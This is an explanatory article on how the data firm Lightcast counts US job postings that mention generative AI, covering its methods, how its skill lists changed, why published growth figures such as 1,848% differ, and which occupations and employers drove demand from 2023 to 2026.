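# Lightcast's counts of generative AI job postings since ChatGPT

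## How Lightcast turns job adverts into a count of generative AI postings

Lightcast is an American company that collects online job adverts, extracts information from their text and sells the resulting data. It grew out of two firms. Burning Glass Technologies began in 1999 with software for analysing résumés, and Emsi began in 2001, when two University of Idaho professors turned their model of colleges' economic impact into a business. According to Lightcast's published history, the private equity firm KKR bought Emsi in 2021 and merged it with Burning Glass. The combined company was called Emsi Burning Glass until 2022, when it became Lightcast. The consultancy BCG (2022) described Lightcast's customers as businesses, education providers and governments. According to Lightcast's *Quantifying AI*, the company has contributed every year since 2021 to the AI Index, the annual report on AI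 from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI).

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, official statistics could not quickly show whether employers were now looking for people who could build or use generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code. AI work spans industries and occupations, so a count by industry misses much of it. In *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, O'Kane argued for using job adverts instead. Surveys often lag by a month or more, while adverts appear daily and list the skills that employers want. With more than 30 million US postings a year, even a rare skill appears often enough to measure. O'Kane was Lightcast's director of research, so the argument also promotes the company's data, though the point about speed is hard to dispute. Since 2023 Lightcast has published counts of US postings that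 mention generative AI, including a widely repeated figure of a 1,848% rise.

### From advert to posting

Lightcast starts by using spiders, programs that copy adverts from job boards and employers' own sites. Its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* gives a total of more than 220,000 current and historical sources. The AI Index appendix gives 51,000 job sites, perhaps because it leaves out the historical ones. Spiders visit the sites that change most the most often. Adverts from sites visited daily appear in the published data within 36 hours.

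Most adverts the spiders find are duplicates, because employers place the same advert on several boards and the boards copy from one another. Lightcast removes the duplicates in two steps. Each spider first skips adverts it has already collected from its own site. Lightcast then compares new adverts across sites by job title, company, location and similar fields, and treats a match within 60 days as a duplicate. Together, these steps remove up to 80% of the adverts. Lightcast calls each remaining advert a job posting.

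Because of the 60-day window, Lightcast can count a job more than once if it is advertised for long enough. In Lightcast's invented example, a marketing job that Google advertised every day for a year on different sites would enter the data six times. A hard-to-fill post can therefore be counted more often than one that an employer fills in a fortnight, and specialist AI jobs may well be hard to fill. Lightcast has also changed its matching rule, according to the methodology to *The Fearless Future* (2025) by the accountancy firm PwC, which bases an annual study on the data. Lightcast used to compare adverts using 436 occupations and now uses about 1,900 occupations and more than 70,000 job titles.

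Lightcast next discards roughly 1% of each month's data as noise, including pyramid schemes and spam, and classifies the rest. It standardizes company names and generally lists subsidiaries under their parent company, so a TikTok advert appears under ByteDance. It records one location per posting, using the first city when an employer lists several. It assigns occupations using hand-written rules, or a machine learning model when no rule fits. These classifications determine which employer, state or occupation a posting is counted under, but not whether it counts as a generative AI posting.

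Skill extraction is the step that matters most for the AI counts. Lightcast uses "skill" to cover tools and knowledge as well as abilities, and its *Beyond The Buzz* (2025) says its list has over 32,000 skills. Software scans each posting for words that match an entry, including abbreviations and older names, and uses the surrounding words to settle ambiguous cases such as "AWS", which may mean Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. The software gives each match a confidence score, and Lightcast keeps those above a threshold, about 13 skills per posting on average. The software also uses context to separate the skills for the job from the employer's description of itself, because a company may mention its AI products in every advert, including those for receptionists.

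### Three counts, one inside another

Lightcast groups related skills into about 400 clusters. In the 2025 report, AI covered nine of these clusters and over 300 skills. The nine included machine learning, robotics, autonomous driving and one named Generative AI. This structure yields three different counts.

The narrowest count covers postings with the single skill "generative artificial intelligence", which means their text contains that term or a variant that Lightcast treats as the same thing. The cluster count is wider and includes every posting with at least one skill from the Generative AI cluster. The widest count is of AI postings, which have at least one skill from anywhere on the AI list. Each wider count includes every posting in the narrower ones.

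In the 2025 report, the Generative AI cluster had about twenty members. Some were products (ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Bard, and the image generators DALL-E and Stable Diffusion). Others were techniques, such as large language modelling (the technology behind ChatGPT), prompt engineering (the wording of instructions for such models) and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The cluster also contained skills that predate ChatGPT by years. Generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that learn by competing with each other, date from 2014, and text to speech is decades older. This is partly why the 2022 figures in Lightcast's report add up to 5,960 US postings, even though ChatGPT was available only in the last month of that year.

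Lightcast has published both versions under much the same name, so a headline about "generative AI jobs" could rest on either. In *The Generative AI Job Market*, Hatton, Magrini and Milde (2025) acknowledged that their article counted the single skill, while the company's report a month earlier had counted the cluster. For 2024, Lightcast counted more than 66,000 US postings using the single skill and over 80,000 using the cluster.

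Organisations that use Lightcast's postings set their own definitions of "AI jobs". The Atlanta Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, defined them in 2024 by a Lightcast category of 173 skills, while PwC's list for 2025 had 376 skills.

### Three invented adverts

Suppose three employers each advertise one job. A logistics firm wants a machine learning engineer who knows PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. A publisher of school materials wants a curriculum writer and says experience with ChatGPT is a plus. A bank wants a developer with experience in generative AI, large language models and prompt engineering. Under the 2025 list, the three postings count as follows.

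| Posting | Single skill | Generative AI cluster | Any AI skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | no | no | yes |
| Curriculum writer | no | yes | yes |
| Developer | yes | yes | yes |
| Number of postings | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The cluster count includes the curriculum writer job because of one optional line, since the definition requires only a mention. O'Kane sees this breadth as a strength because it lets the data cover people who use AI tools as well as people who build them. But the count also gives equal weight to a writer who might use ChatGPT for copy-editing and a developer who will work on language models all day.

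Lightcast also publishes counts for individual skills, but adding them together counts a posting once for each skill it mentions. In the example, generative AI, large language models, prompt engineering and ChatGPT each have a count of one. The sum is four, but there are only two postings, because the developer's posting mentions three of the skills.

Adding up skill counts also overstates the number of postings in the full US data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts US counts for ten generative AI skills in 2025, from 138,188 for generative artificial intelligence itself and 38,526 for large language modelling down to about 700 for the rarest. The ten add up to roughly 219,000. Other figures in the chapter allow an estimate of the actual number of postings. California's 170,881 AI postings were 17.18% of the national total, which puts that total near 995,000. AI postings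 were 2.56% of all US postings and postings in the Generative AI cluster were 0.41%, so the cluster held about 160,000 postings. The sum of the skill counts is more than a third higher than that.

### Where the count can go wrong

Some jobs are never advertised online. Restaurants put signs in the window, and unions fill places through hiring halls. Lightcast estimates that its data represent over 99% of US labour demand, based on a comparison with the government's survey of job openings, according to the appendix to Stanford HAI's AI Index. But the Atlanta Fed cites estimates that employers post only 60 to 70% of vacancies online. The lower range is probably the safer guide to coverage, because repeated adverts for some jobs can bring Lightcast's total close to the official one even if other vacancies are missing.

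Missing the jobs that aren't advertised online has a limited effect on counts of generative AI postings, because employers do advertise the skilled office and technical jobs that call for it online. O'Kane points out that the gap is more likely to affect jobs in which people merely use AI. If the missing jobs rarely involve AI, leaving them out hardly changes the number of AI postings but overstates their share of all postings.

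Employers also leave some skills out of the adverts they do place. Few still ask office workers for experience with email, and a company whose staff all use Copilot may see no reason to mention it. Lightcast acknowledges that its data can miss skills that employers regard as implicit. These omissions make the count understate demand for AI skills, and the gap could widen as the tools become more common.

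Hype can inflate the count. O'Kane warned that employers might add AI skills to adverts "as a matter of hype", with no real need for them. In a 2023 study, researchers from Lightcast and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, guarded against this by dividing AI skills into generic and specific ones and counting a job only if it required at least one specific skill. Lightcast's standard definition has no such filter, so an advert that merely mentions "artificial intelligence" is counted. There is no good way to tell from an advert's text whether the employer really wants the AI skills it lists.

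Not every advert leads to a hire, either. Some companies keep adverts up to gather résumés, after choosing an internal candidate, or during a hiring freeze. Lightcast acknowledges this, calling postings a measure of "recruitment marketing by employers purportedly looking to fill job vacancies". Its cleaning removes scams and spam, but none of the steps it describes tests whether an employer intends to hire. Postings can also undercount jobs, since a single advert may cover several openings. Even a posting that leads to a hire is not evidence of how much anyone at the firm uses AI.

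These errors need not distort a trend if they stay about the same size from year to year. Errors from hype and unstated skills are the least likely to stay constant, because both depend on how employers talk about AI, which has changed a great deal since 2022.

### A list that keeps changing

Lightcast updates its skills library every month because a fixed list drawn up in 2022 would have missed most of what followed. Each version adds new skills and changes how Lightcast identifies existing ones. Lightcast also reprocesses its whole archive each month with the latest version, so when it introduced the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could find that skill in old postings as well as new ones. Within a single publication, figures for different years are therefore normally based on the same list, so they are comparable in that respect. Figures from publications of different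 years may not be comparable.

Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that the company added 24 skills and a tenth cluster for the 2026 edition of the AI Index. The new cluster covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. In the full list that Stanford HAI printed, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Bard and the agent-building tools CrewAI and LangGraph are under AI agents, but all five were in the Generative AI cluster in Lightcast's July 2025 report. Between the two reports, the Generative AI cluster gained newer entries such as context engineering and AI-generated code.

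The invented curriculum writer posting belongs to the Generative AI cluster under the 2025 list but not under the 2026 list, although it remains an AI posting. The cluster total for the three adverts therefore drops from two to one, although the adverts are unchanged. The single-skill count stays at one, so the single skill is the steadier measure across editions, though even its past values move a little. Lightcast had given the 2024 figure as more than 66,000, but it was 65,557 in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI notes there that historical counts may differ from earlier editions and that year-over-year trends remain consistent.

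Revisions can also raise totals. PwC told readers of its 2025 study that Lightcast's longer list of AI skills had increased the number of jobs classed as AI jobs. Changes unrelated to AI can also raise counts. In August 2026, better recognition of place names raised recent monthly posting counts in New Zealand by 3 to 16%, according to Lightcast's *Analyst Platform Changelog*.

The largest recent overhaul came on 23 October 2026, when Lightcast merged over 1,000 overlapping skills and created a category for artificial intelligence and machine learning in its main software for customers, with subdivisions including "Applied Generative AI" and "AI Copilots and Chatbots". Lightcast says the merger loses no information, because postings tagged with an old skill now carry the one that replaced it. But the current "Applied Generative AI" subdivision may not match the skill cluster used in the 2025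 report or the one used in the 2026 AI Index.

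## The growth figures from 2023 to 2026 and why they differ

In April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Lightcast economist Bledi Taska reported in *What Job Postings Tell Us About AI's Future* that few postings mentioned generative AI or related skills, though the number was growing fast. The biggest jump had come between 2021 and 2022, which Taska linked to the popularity of image generators in the summer of 2022 and of ChatGPT that December. Taska charted ChatGPT separately because the AI figures Lightcast had just supplied to the AI Index left it out.

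### The 1,848% rise

The widely repeated figure came from a Lightcast press release of 19 October 2023. The trade news site HR Dive (2023) reported that generative AI postings had gone from 519 in 2022 to more than 10,000. Recruiting News Network's *Job Seekers Are on the Hunt, Focused on AI Roles, LinkedIn Says* (2023) gave the exact count, 10,113. The percentage is the increase divided by the 2022 count:

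(10,113 − 519) ÷ 519 ≈ 18.48, or 1,848%

Postings rose from 519 in 2022 to 10,113, about 19.5 times as many. The increase of about 1,850% is so large mainly because 519 is so small. If there had been 100 more postings in 2022, a tiny number for a database of this size, the increase would have been 1,534%.

The calculation also compares part of 2023 with all of 2022, which understates the growth. The exact end date of the count is unclear. Recruiting News Network put it in mid-October, while HR Dive said a related count of all AI postings ended in September. Lightcast later reported 15,410 postings for all of 2023, which would make the rise from 2022 about 2,870%.

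Lightcast also said in the release, as quoted by HR Dive, that generative AI "remains comparatively small". Employers had asked for machine learning in 163,559 postings, and AI postings of all kinds totaled more than 385,000 so far in 2023. Generative AI therefore appeared in about 2.6% of AI postings.

### Full-year counts

The 15,410 figure appears in Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report*, which summarizes the company's contribution to the 2024 edition. A year later, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025) gave 15,741 postings for 2023 and 66,635 for 2024, a rise of 323%. Lightcast rounded the 2023 count to 16,000 in its own summary. For 2025, Stanford HAI reported 138,188 postings, up 111% from a slightly revised 2024 count.

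| Published | Measure | Period | US postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Single skill (almost certainly) | 2022 | 519 |
| October 2023 | Single skill (almost certainly) | 2023, to September or mid-October | 10,113 |
| 2024 | Single skill | 2023 | 15,410 |
| April 2025 | Single skill | 2023 | 15,741 |
| April 2025 | Single skill | 2024 | 66,635 |
| July 2025 | Generative AI cluster | 2022 | 5,960 |
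| July 2025 | Generative AI cluster | 2024 | 79,435 |
| 2026 | Single skill | 2024 | 65,557 |
| 2026 | Single skill | 2025 | 138,188 |

Percentage growth slowed sharply between 2024 and 2025, but the number of postings added rose from about 51,000 to about 73,000. Hatton and colleagues counted 55 postings in January 2021 and nearly 10,000 in May 2025, almost as many as in the part of 2023 that the 1,848% figure covers.

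Wider coverage may explain some of the increase in 2025, but probably not much. *Lighcast Postings (US)* reports that the company restored one job site, added several specialist boards and improved its collection from employers' own sites, which raised US volumes in June and July 2025. The AI Index figures imply that US postings rose about 6%, from roughly 37 million in 2024 to 39 million in 2025, while the single-skill count more than doubled. Coverage could explain much of that growth only if the new sources were unusually rich in generative AI jobs.

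Counts for other skills also rose steeply, though at different times. In the table below, the 2023 and 2024 figures come from Kariuki and the 2025 figures come from Stanford HAI.

| Skill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 15,741 | 66,635 | 138,188 |
| Large language modeling | 4,956 | 19,562 | 38,526 |
| Prompt engineering | 1,393 | 6,263 | 22,227 |
| ChatGPT | 3,047 | 5,664 | 14,376 |
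| Retrieval-augmented generation | 132 | 2,834 | 12,609 |

Large language modeling kept pace with the general term. Retrieval-augmented generation went from almost nothing to more than half the count for prompt engineering.

### Thirteen-fold or 127-fold

The 519 postings that HR Dive reported were almost certainly for the single skill rather than the cluster, although HR Dive did not specify which. The cluster figures that Lightcast published in July 2025 add up to 5,960 for 2022, more than eleven times as many. The 10,113 postings for roughly the first nine months of 2023 also fit well with the 15,410 that Lightcast later gave for the single skill over the whole year.

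In 2024 the cluster total was only about a fifth higher than the single-skill total, but the two measures give very different growth rates. Postings in the cluster grew 13-fold between 2022 and 2024, from 5,960 to 79,435, while single-skill postings grew 127-fold, from 519 to 66,000.

The gap comes almost entirely from the base year. The cluster's older skills already appeared in adverts in 2022, while few adverts used the phrase "generative AI" before ChatGPT made it common. Some of the 127-fold growth probably reflects the spread of the phrase. An employer hiring for text generation in early 2022 might have asked for natural language processing, then called the same work generative AI two years later. The 13-fold figure is less affected by this, so it is the better guide to how much demand for the technology grew, although older skills such as text to speech pull it down.

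Even the cluster's growth rate differs between publications. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put the cluster at 0.05% of US postings in 2023, more than ten times its share in 2022. In the next edition, Kariuki put it at 0.22% in 2024, nearly four times the 2023 share. Together these figures imply that the share grew around 40-fold from 2022 to 2024, three times the rate in Lightcast's July 2025 report. The difference most likely comes from a change in the list of skills, because adding a few older skills to the cluster would raise the small 2022 base by a far larger percentage than the 2024 total.

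### Agentic AI and the supposed fall in ChatGPT mentions

Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that the new agentic AI cluster rose from 0.06% of US postings in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025, an increase of more than 280%, and reached nearly 90,000 postings. Hatton and Lowney's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* puts the total at over 86,000. The single skill "agentic AI" grew far faster, by 10,854%, from 151 postings to 16,541. As with generative AI, this is because the narrow term started from almost nothing, while the cluster already contained older skills.

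Many of those older skills have little to do with agents. ChatGPT, conversational AI and chatbots made up about 61% of all mentions of the cluster's skills in 2024 and about 30% in 2025. The 86,000 "agentic AI" postings therefore include those that mention ChatGPT and no other skill in the cluster, so the total is a poor estimate of how many employers want people to build or run agents.

Hatton and Lowney also wrote that postings mentioning ChatGPT and chatbots had decreased, and Lightcast repeated the claim in its summary of the 2026 AI Index. The AI Index's own counts contradict this. ChatGPT mentions rose 160%, from 5,535 in 2024 to 14,376 in 2025, and chatbot mentions nearly doubled. (One chart in the chapter has some labels in the wrong order, but the accompanying chart of shares and the previous edition's count for 2024 both show that these figures are ChatGPT's.) ChatGPT's share of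 mentions within the agentic cluster did fall, from 25.3% to 16.4%, because newer skills grew faster.

Stanford HAI made a similar slip in the text of the chapter, which describes the decline as a fall in the share of AI postings that mentioned ChatGPT. That share rose from about 0.8% of some 660,000 AI postings in 2024 to about 1.4% of some 995,000 in 2025. The chapter also says generative AI lost 5% of its share of AI postings, but that figure refers to the share of all mentions of generative AI skills that went to the single skill "generative AI". The skill's share of AI postings rose from about 10% to 14%.

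### Why AI postings fell in 2023

Generative AI postings multiplied in 2023, but AI postings as a whole fell as a share of US job postings, from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, according to the 2024 AI Index. Every AI cluster except generative AI lost share, and generative AI was too small to make up for the decline in machine learning and other established fields.

Lightcast gave two explanations for the fall in the national share of AI jobs, both about large employers. First, many of the companies that post the most AI jobs, including Amazon, Deloitte and Capital One, had cut back their postings overall. When employers with an unusually high proportion of AI jobs post fewer jobs, the national share falls even if their mix of jobs stays the same. Second, some companies had changed their mix. Amazon advertised relatively more jobs for delivery drivers, packagers and mail room workers, and relatively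 fewer for software developers and data scientists.

Stanford HAI introduced this account with the words "Lightcast speculates". Hatton (2024), in *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?*, called it "one potential explanation" but argued that demand for AI was still rising steadily, citing heavy investment in AI firms and Samsung's strong earnings. That is weak evidence about hiring, since a company can spend heavily on chips and data centres without advertising more jobs. Most of the countries in the AI Index, not just the US, saw a fall in 2023, which suggests a broader cause than the decisions of a few American employers.

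The job site Indeed found the same split in its data. Its research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab (2023), searched US postings for terms such as "generative AI", "large language models" and "Chat GPT". The share containing any of these terms rose from near zero to 0.05% by the end of August 2023, growing five-fold in the last four months. The share with any AI term fell from 3.3% in March 2022 to 1.7%. That decline began eight months before ChatGPT came out, a detail that Lightcast's annual figures are too infrequent to show.

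Indeed's data also explain the decline more clearly. Postings for mathematics jobs, a category that includes data science, had fallen 56% from their early-2022 peak, and software development postings had fallen 65%, while total postings were still more than 25% above their pre-pandemic level. AI jobs are concentrated in the fields that shrank, so their share of all postings fell too. Mathematics and software development still made up about the same proportions of AI postings as in 2019, so Indeed attributed the decline to the wider tech slowdown rather than to AI jobs moving out of tech. Lightcast's explanation fits within this one, because Amazon's move away from software jobs would be part of the same slowdown.

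Indeed's and Lightcast's data are not fully independent, because Lightcast collects adverts from Indeed as well as from other sites. But the two companies use different search terms and samples, so Indeed's results make it unlikely that Lightcast's skills list produced the split. *Recent Trends in the Demand for AI Skills* (Mohnen and Lee, 2024), by researchers at the Atlanta Fed, used Lightcast data with a different list of AI skills. It found a slight dip too, and also linked it to a slowdown in the tech sector.

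### The recovery and the recalculated past

The recovery began while tech hiring was still falling. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) found that the share of postings that involved AI rose from 1.64% in June 2023 to 2% by the end of February 2024. Software development postings fell another 11% over the same period, but the proportion of them that involved AI rose from 19% to 22%. Generative AI terms appeared in 0.11% of all postings by the end of February 2024, up from 0.003% in January 2023.

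Lightcast's data also show a recovery. Mohnen and Lee found that AI jobs made up 1.62% of postings in the first eight months of 2024. The Atlanta Fed's *By Degrees* (2025) gave a share of 1.7% for the whole year, up 0.4 percentage points from 2023. Kariuki reported a rise from 1.4% in 2023 to 1.8% in 2024, although the previous edition of the AI Index had given 1.6% for 2023.

For 2025, Stanford HAI reported an AI share of 2.56%. Lightcast described this as an increase of 55% on 2024 and 72% on 2022, but the shares it had supplied earlier, 1.8% for 2024 and 2.0% for 2022, give increases of about 42% and 28%. Lightcast must have lowered the earlier shares, since its percentages imply about 1.65% for 2024 and 1.49% for 2022.

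| Year | First published AI share | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.0% | about 1.5% (implied in 2026) |
| 2023 | 1.6% | 1.4% (published in 2025) |
| 2024 | 1.8% | about 1.65% (implied in 2026) |
| 2025 | 2.56% | none yet |

The industry figures confirm the revision. The 2025 edition gave an AI share of 9.33% in 2024 for the information sector, which includes software publishers and media companies. The 2026 edition gave 7.82% for the same sector and year.

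The cause is less clear. Adding skills to the AI list would normally raise past shares, and the single-skill count for 2024 fell by less than 2%, so most of the change must come from other AI skills or from the total number of postings. Lightcast's published notes on revisions to its global data include a table of volume changes, but it covers 20 countries and not the US. The AI Index says that trends remain consistent, but this is only loosely true of the US AI share, which was lower in 2024 than in 2022 in the figures first published and higher in the recalculated series.

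The share seems to have kept rising in 2026. Hatton and Lowney reported that specialist AI occupations made up 0.3% of US postings in the first quarter and accounted for 7% of "AI adoption", by which they appear to mean postings that mention AI skills. If so, AI postings were about 4% of the total. Both inputs are rounded, so the true figure could be from about 3.3% to 5.4%, but even 3.3% is well above the 2.56% for 2025.

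## Which occupations and employers drove the growth

In April 2023, the job titles and employers with the most generative AI postings were all closely focused on AI, according to Taska. A company hiring a marketing designer did not yet ask for experience with an image generator. Data scientists, software engineers and machine learning engineers still led in October, but HR Dive reported that curriculum writers, who prepare teaching materials, were also in demand. O'Kane thought they "may be the first sign of the second wave of AI", in which the technology changes jobs outside the tech industry.

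O'Kane distinguished employers that build AI from those that want staff who can use it. Meta, Amazon and Capital One were mostly hiring technical staff to develop AI. Chegg, an online education company, wanted curriculum writers and social media strategists who could work faster with AI tools. Business Insider (2023) found that Chegg was offering contract writers $40 to $120 an hour to produce lesson plans and other course materials with AI. Chegg's adverts described experience with tools like ChatGPT as an ideal skill.

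Many companies hire both people who build generative AI and people who use it. Amazon also wanted a strategist to help customers use generative AI, and Scale AI, which helps other companies train their models, was looking for an account executive. A ranking of employers therefore cannot show how many postings were for builders and how many were for users.

### The leading employers in 2023

Business Insider published Lightcast's counts for the nine companies with the most generative AI postings between September 2022 and September 2023. The article's Indian edition lists only eight. The ninth was Capital One, with 305 postings, according to Thaka's *Big tech companies are increasingly hiring for AI role*, a summary on a news aggregator. HR Dive's list supports this by placing Capital One between Meta and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where a count of 305 would put it.

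| Employer | Main business | Postings |
|---|---|---|
| Chegg | Online education | 377 |
| Meta | Social media | 330 |
| Capital One | Banking | 305 |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | US government research | 273 |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud computing | 181 |
| Accenture | Consulting | 168 |
| Nvidia | AI chips | 162 |
| Scale AI | Training AI models | 153 |
| Cornerstone OnDemand | Human resources software | 119 |

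The first company on HR Dive's list, which came from Lightcast's October press release, is missing from this table. It is Fud, an app for people who want to earn money from side jobs. The other companies are listed in order of their number of postings, so Fud probably had more than 377, yet the job site Jobgether listed it as having two to ten employees. In one advert there, Fud sought a "Generative AI (ChatGPT, HustleGPT, AutoGPT) Side Hustle Expert" to join its community and mentor other members. In another, Fud asked for little more than ambition and a smartphone, and told applicants to download the app and start building their own business.

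Adverts like these recruit app users rather than staff. A tiny company could reach hundreds of postings by repeating such an advert for many cities, because Lightcast compares locations as well as job titles when checking for duplicates. Business Insider's list may omit Fud because someone noticed the problem, but neither outlet explains the difference.

A company could top the list with a few hundred adverts because the total was so small. Chegg's 377 postings were less than 4% of the 10,113 that Lightcast had counted in 2023, and roughly one in 100,000 US postings of all kinds. The research firm GlobalData counted even smaller numbers for the top companies. According to Verdict's *Meta leads hiring frenzy in generative AI* (2023), Meta led with 200 vacancies between January and mid-July, followed by Microsoft with 54 and Concentrix, a customer service company, with 53.

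The counts are also a poor guide to the size of a company's AI plans. In June 2023 Accenture announced that it would double its AI staff to 80,000, partly by hiring, but Lightcast counted only 168 postings from the company. US adverts do not include hiring abroad or the retraining of existing staff. Nvidia told Business Insider in mid-November that it had more than 120 generative AI jobs open at once, not far below its 162 postings for the whole year to September.

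### Consultancies move up the list

In August 2025, Hatton and colleagues listed Amazon, Accenture, Deloitte, Meta, KPMG, Google, PwC, Cognizant, Capital One and Apple as the employers with the most generative AI postings. Only Amazon, Accenture, Meta and Capital One were also among the leaders in 2023. Half of the firms on the new list sell consulting or IT services: Accenture, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and Cognizant.

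Hatton and colleagues inferred that the consultancies were "positioning as AI transformation partners" and would probably speed up adoption among their clients. The first inference is plausible, since consultancies make their money from client work. Many of the adverts also required security clearances, which fits work for government clients, although defence companies and laboratories require them too. In *Who is Building the Generative AI We Use?*, Napper and Magrini (2025) found that Amazon, Meta, Apple and Google employed the most specialist AI engineers and were recruiting the most. They named no consultancies among the leading employers, which suggests that consultancies were mainly hiring people to apply AI rather than to develop new models.

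But the big consultancies advertise so many jobs that their size alone could put them on the list. They also use AI internally, so some of the adverts may be for auditors who know Copilot rather than for developers on clients' projects. Lightcast has not published a breakdown separating the two. The prediction about clients has less support, because an advert from Deloitte shows at most that the firm expects to sell AI projects, not that anyone has bought one.

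If consultancies build AI for clients, the employer ranking understates demand at other employers. When a hospital pays Accenture to build a system, the postings for that work appear under Accenture.

The leading occupations changed less than the employers. Data scientists (3,301 postings) and machine learning engineers (2,951) still led. Hatton and colleagues pointed to solutions architects, product managers and enterprise architects as evidence that generative AI had spread across business functions. That is a generous reading, because both kinds of architect design computer systems and many product managers work on software.

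### Most of the growth was in IT jobs

Lightcast's July 2025 report is the best source on which occupations drove the growth. It divides postings in the Generative AI cluster into three groups: generative AI engineers, other IT jobs and jobs outside IT.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Growth | Share in 2022 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI engineers | 1,620 | 11,160 | 7-fold | 27% | 14% |
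| Other IT jobs | 1,120 | 39,230 | 35-fold | 19% | 49% |
| Jobs outside IT | 3,220 | 29,045 | 9-fold | 54% | 37% |
| Total | 5,960 | 79,435 | 13-fold | 100% | 100% |

Generative AI engineers accounted for 13% of the increase, other IT jobs for 52% and jobs outside IT for 35%. Most of the growth therefore came from employers adding generative AI to established IT jobs, such as software developer, rather than from a new occupation. Lightcast emphasized the growth in jobs outside IT, which it put at 800%. But generative AI postings as a whole grew faster, so the share outside IT fell from 54% to 37%.

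The 54% is a weak baseline, though, because most of the cluster's 2022 postings were counted for older skills, some of which have long been used outside IT. The 1,620 postings for generative AI engineers outnumber the 519 that used the term "generative AI", so Lightcast apparently applied the job title retrospectively to similar work. This makes the fall from 54% to 37% poor evidence that generative AI became more of an IT specialism. The 2024 share is more reliable because most of the cluster's postings mentioned generative AI by name by then.

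The number of adverts for generative AI engineers, 11,160 in 2024, is also surprisingly high. Napper and Magrini estimated that the US had about 40,000 specialist AI engineers of all kinds in 2025, and described generative AI engineers as rarer still. The occupation may have been growing very fast, but repeated adverts and unfilled jobs could also explain the high number.

### Why 51% of AI postings were outside IT

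The same report found that 51% of all AI postings in 2024 were outside IT, up from 39% in 2019 and 44% in 2022. This share can differ from the 37% for generative AI because AI postings also cover machine learning, robotics and other fields. In transportation, for example, 40% of AI postings mentioned autonomous driving and 4% mentioned generative AI.

Jobs outside IT make up 51% of AI postings but an estimated 37% of generative AI postings. Lightcast found that 16% of AI postings in IT mentioned the Generative AI cluster. The proportion outside IT is about 9%, an estimate worked back from the totals. Out of 100 AI postings, these rates give about 8 generative AI postings among the 49 in IT and between 4 and 5 among the 51 outside it. The 9% estimate fits the figures for individual fields, which range from 1% in construction to 17% in design, media and writing.

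Lightcast sorted postings by occupation, not industry, so the 51% it described as "outside the tech sector" are postings for non-IT occupations at any kind of employer. A marketing manager at Google counts as outside IT, while a software developer at a hospital counts as IT. Lightcast also places product managers in marketing, even if they manage software. Many of the AI jobs outside IT are highly technical. In finance, about 26% of postings for quantitative analysts, who build mathematical models of markets and risk, listed AI skills, compared with less than 1% for accounting clerks.

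A slump in IT hiring probably explains part of the shift as well. AI skills appeared in 11.06% of IT postings in 2022 and 14% in 2024, a faster proportional rise than in 14 of the other 24 fields. Yet IT's share of all AI postings fell from 56% to 49%, most likely because IT jobs had become a smaller part of the market. This matches the sharp fall in software postings on Indeed. Such a decline can reduce IT's share of AI postings even if AI skills are not spreading any faster elsewhere.

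Employers outside IT also tend to describe AI in more general terms, which makes it harder to tell what the person hired would do. In sales, 68% of AI postings mentioned a skill from the broad artificial intelligence cluster and 28% mentioned machine learning. In IT, the figures were 51% and 71%.

Despite these caveats, there is evidence that the spread is real. The Atlanta Fed also found, in Lightcast data up to August 2024, that demand for AI skills was spreading to more occupations and industries. Similarly, a Singapore government agency examined over 300,000 postings a year and found that about 60% of those linked to AI in 2025 were for non-tech roles, according to AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026).

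### Large differences between fields

"Outside IT" includes fields ranging from marketing, where 8.11% of postings mentioned an AI skill in 2024, to healthcare, where 0.37% did. Multiplying each field's AI share by the share of its AI postings that mentioned the Generative AI cluster roughly estimates how common generative AI was in its postings.

| Field | Postings with any AI skill | AI postings in the Generative AI cluster | All postings in the cluster (estimate) |
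|---|---|---|---|
| IT and computer science | 14.00% | 16% | 2.2% |
| Marketing and public relations | 8.11% | 16% | 1.3% |
| Science and research | 6.16% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Design, media and writing | 3.06% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Engineering | 3.80% | 4% | 0.15% |
| Education and training | 1.34% | 10% | 0.13% |
| Finance | 1.33% | 8% | 0.11% |
| Healthcare | 0.37% | 2% | 0.007% |

About one in 75 marketing postings mentioned generative AI, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 healthcare postings. Engineering has a higher share of AI postings than design, media and writing, but those postings are more often about autonomous driving and robotics.

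Education shows how far O'Kane's second wave had come since 2023. AI skills appeared in 5.5% of postings for curriculum and instructional designers, still the highest share in the field, compared with about 0.6% for primary and secondary school teachers.

AI postings made up the largest share of job postings in 2025 in the information sector (13.2%), followed by professional, scientific and technical services, which include consulting (6.5%), and finance and insurance (5.3%), according to Stanford HAI. Finance ranks much higher here than in the table because banks and insurers also employ software developers and data scientists, whom Lightcast's occupational figures count under IT.

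### Who is hiring for agentic AI

Large companies placed an outsized share of postings for agentic AI, the newest category. Hatton and Lowney found that the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, placed about 30% of agentic AI postings in 2025 but only 12% of postings overall. The top 100 alone placed about 13% of agentic AI postings. Amazon, Microsoft, KPMG and Accenture were among the ten largest recruiters, and Hatton and Lowney again concluded that the consultancies were building systems to sell as well as to use.

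Six of the ten leading occupations were technical, including software developers and machine learning engineers. The median salary was $153,000, compared with $141,000 for AI postings in general. Both findings suggest that employers mostly wanted people to build AI tools. Some employers may have wanted people to use the tools instead, since a posting that mentions only ChatGPT also counts as agentic AI.

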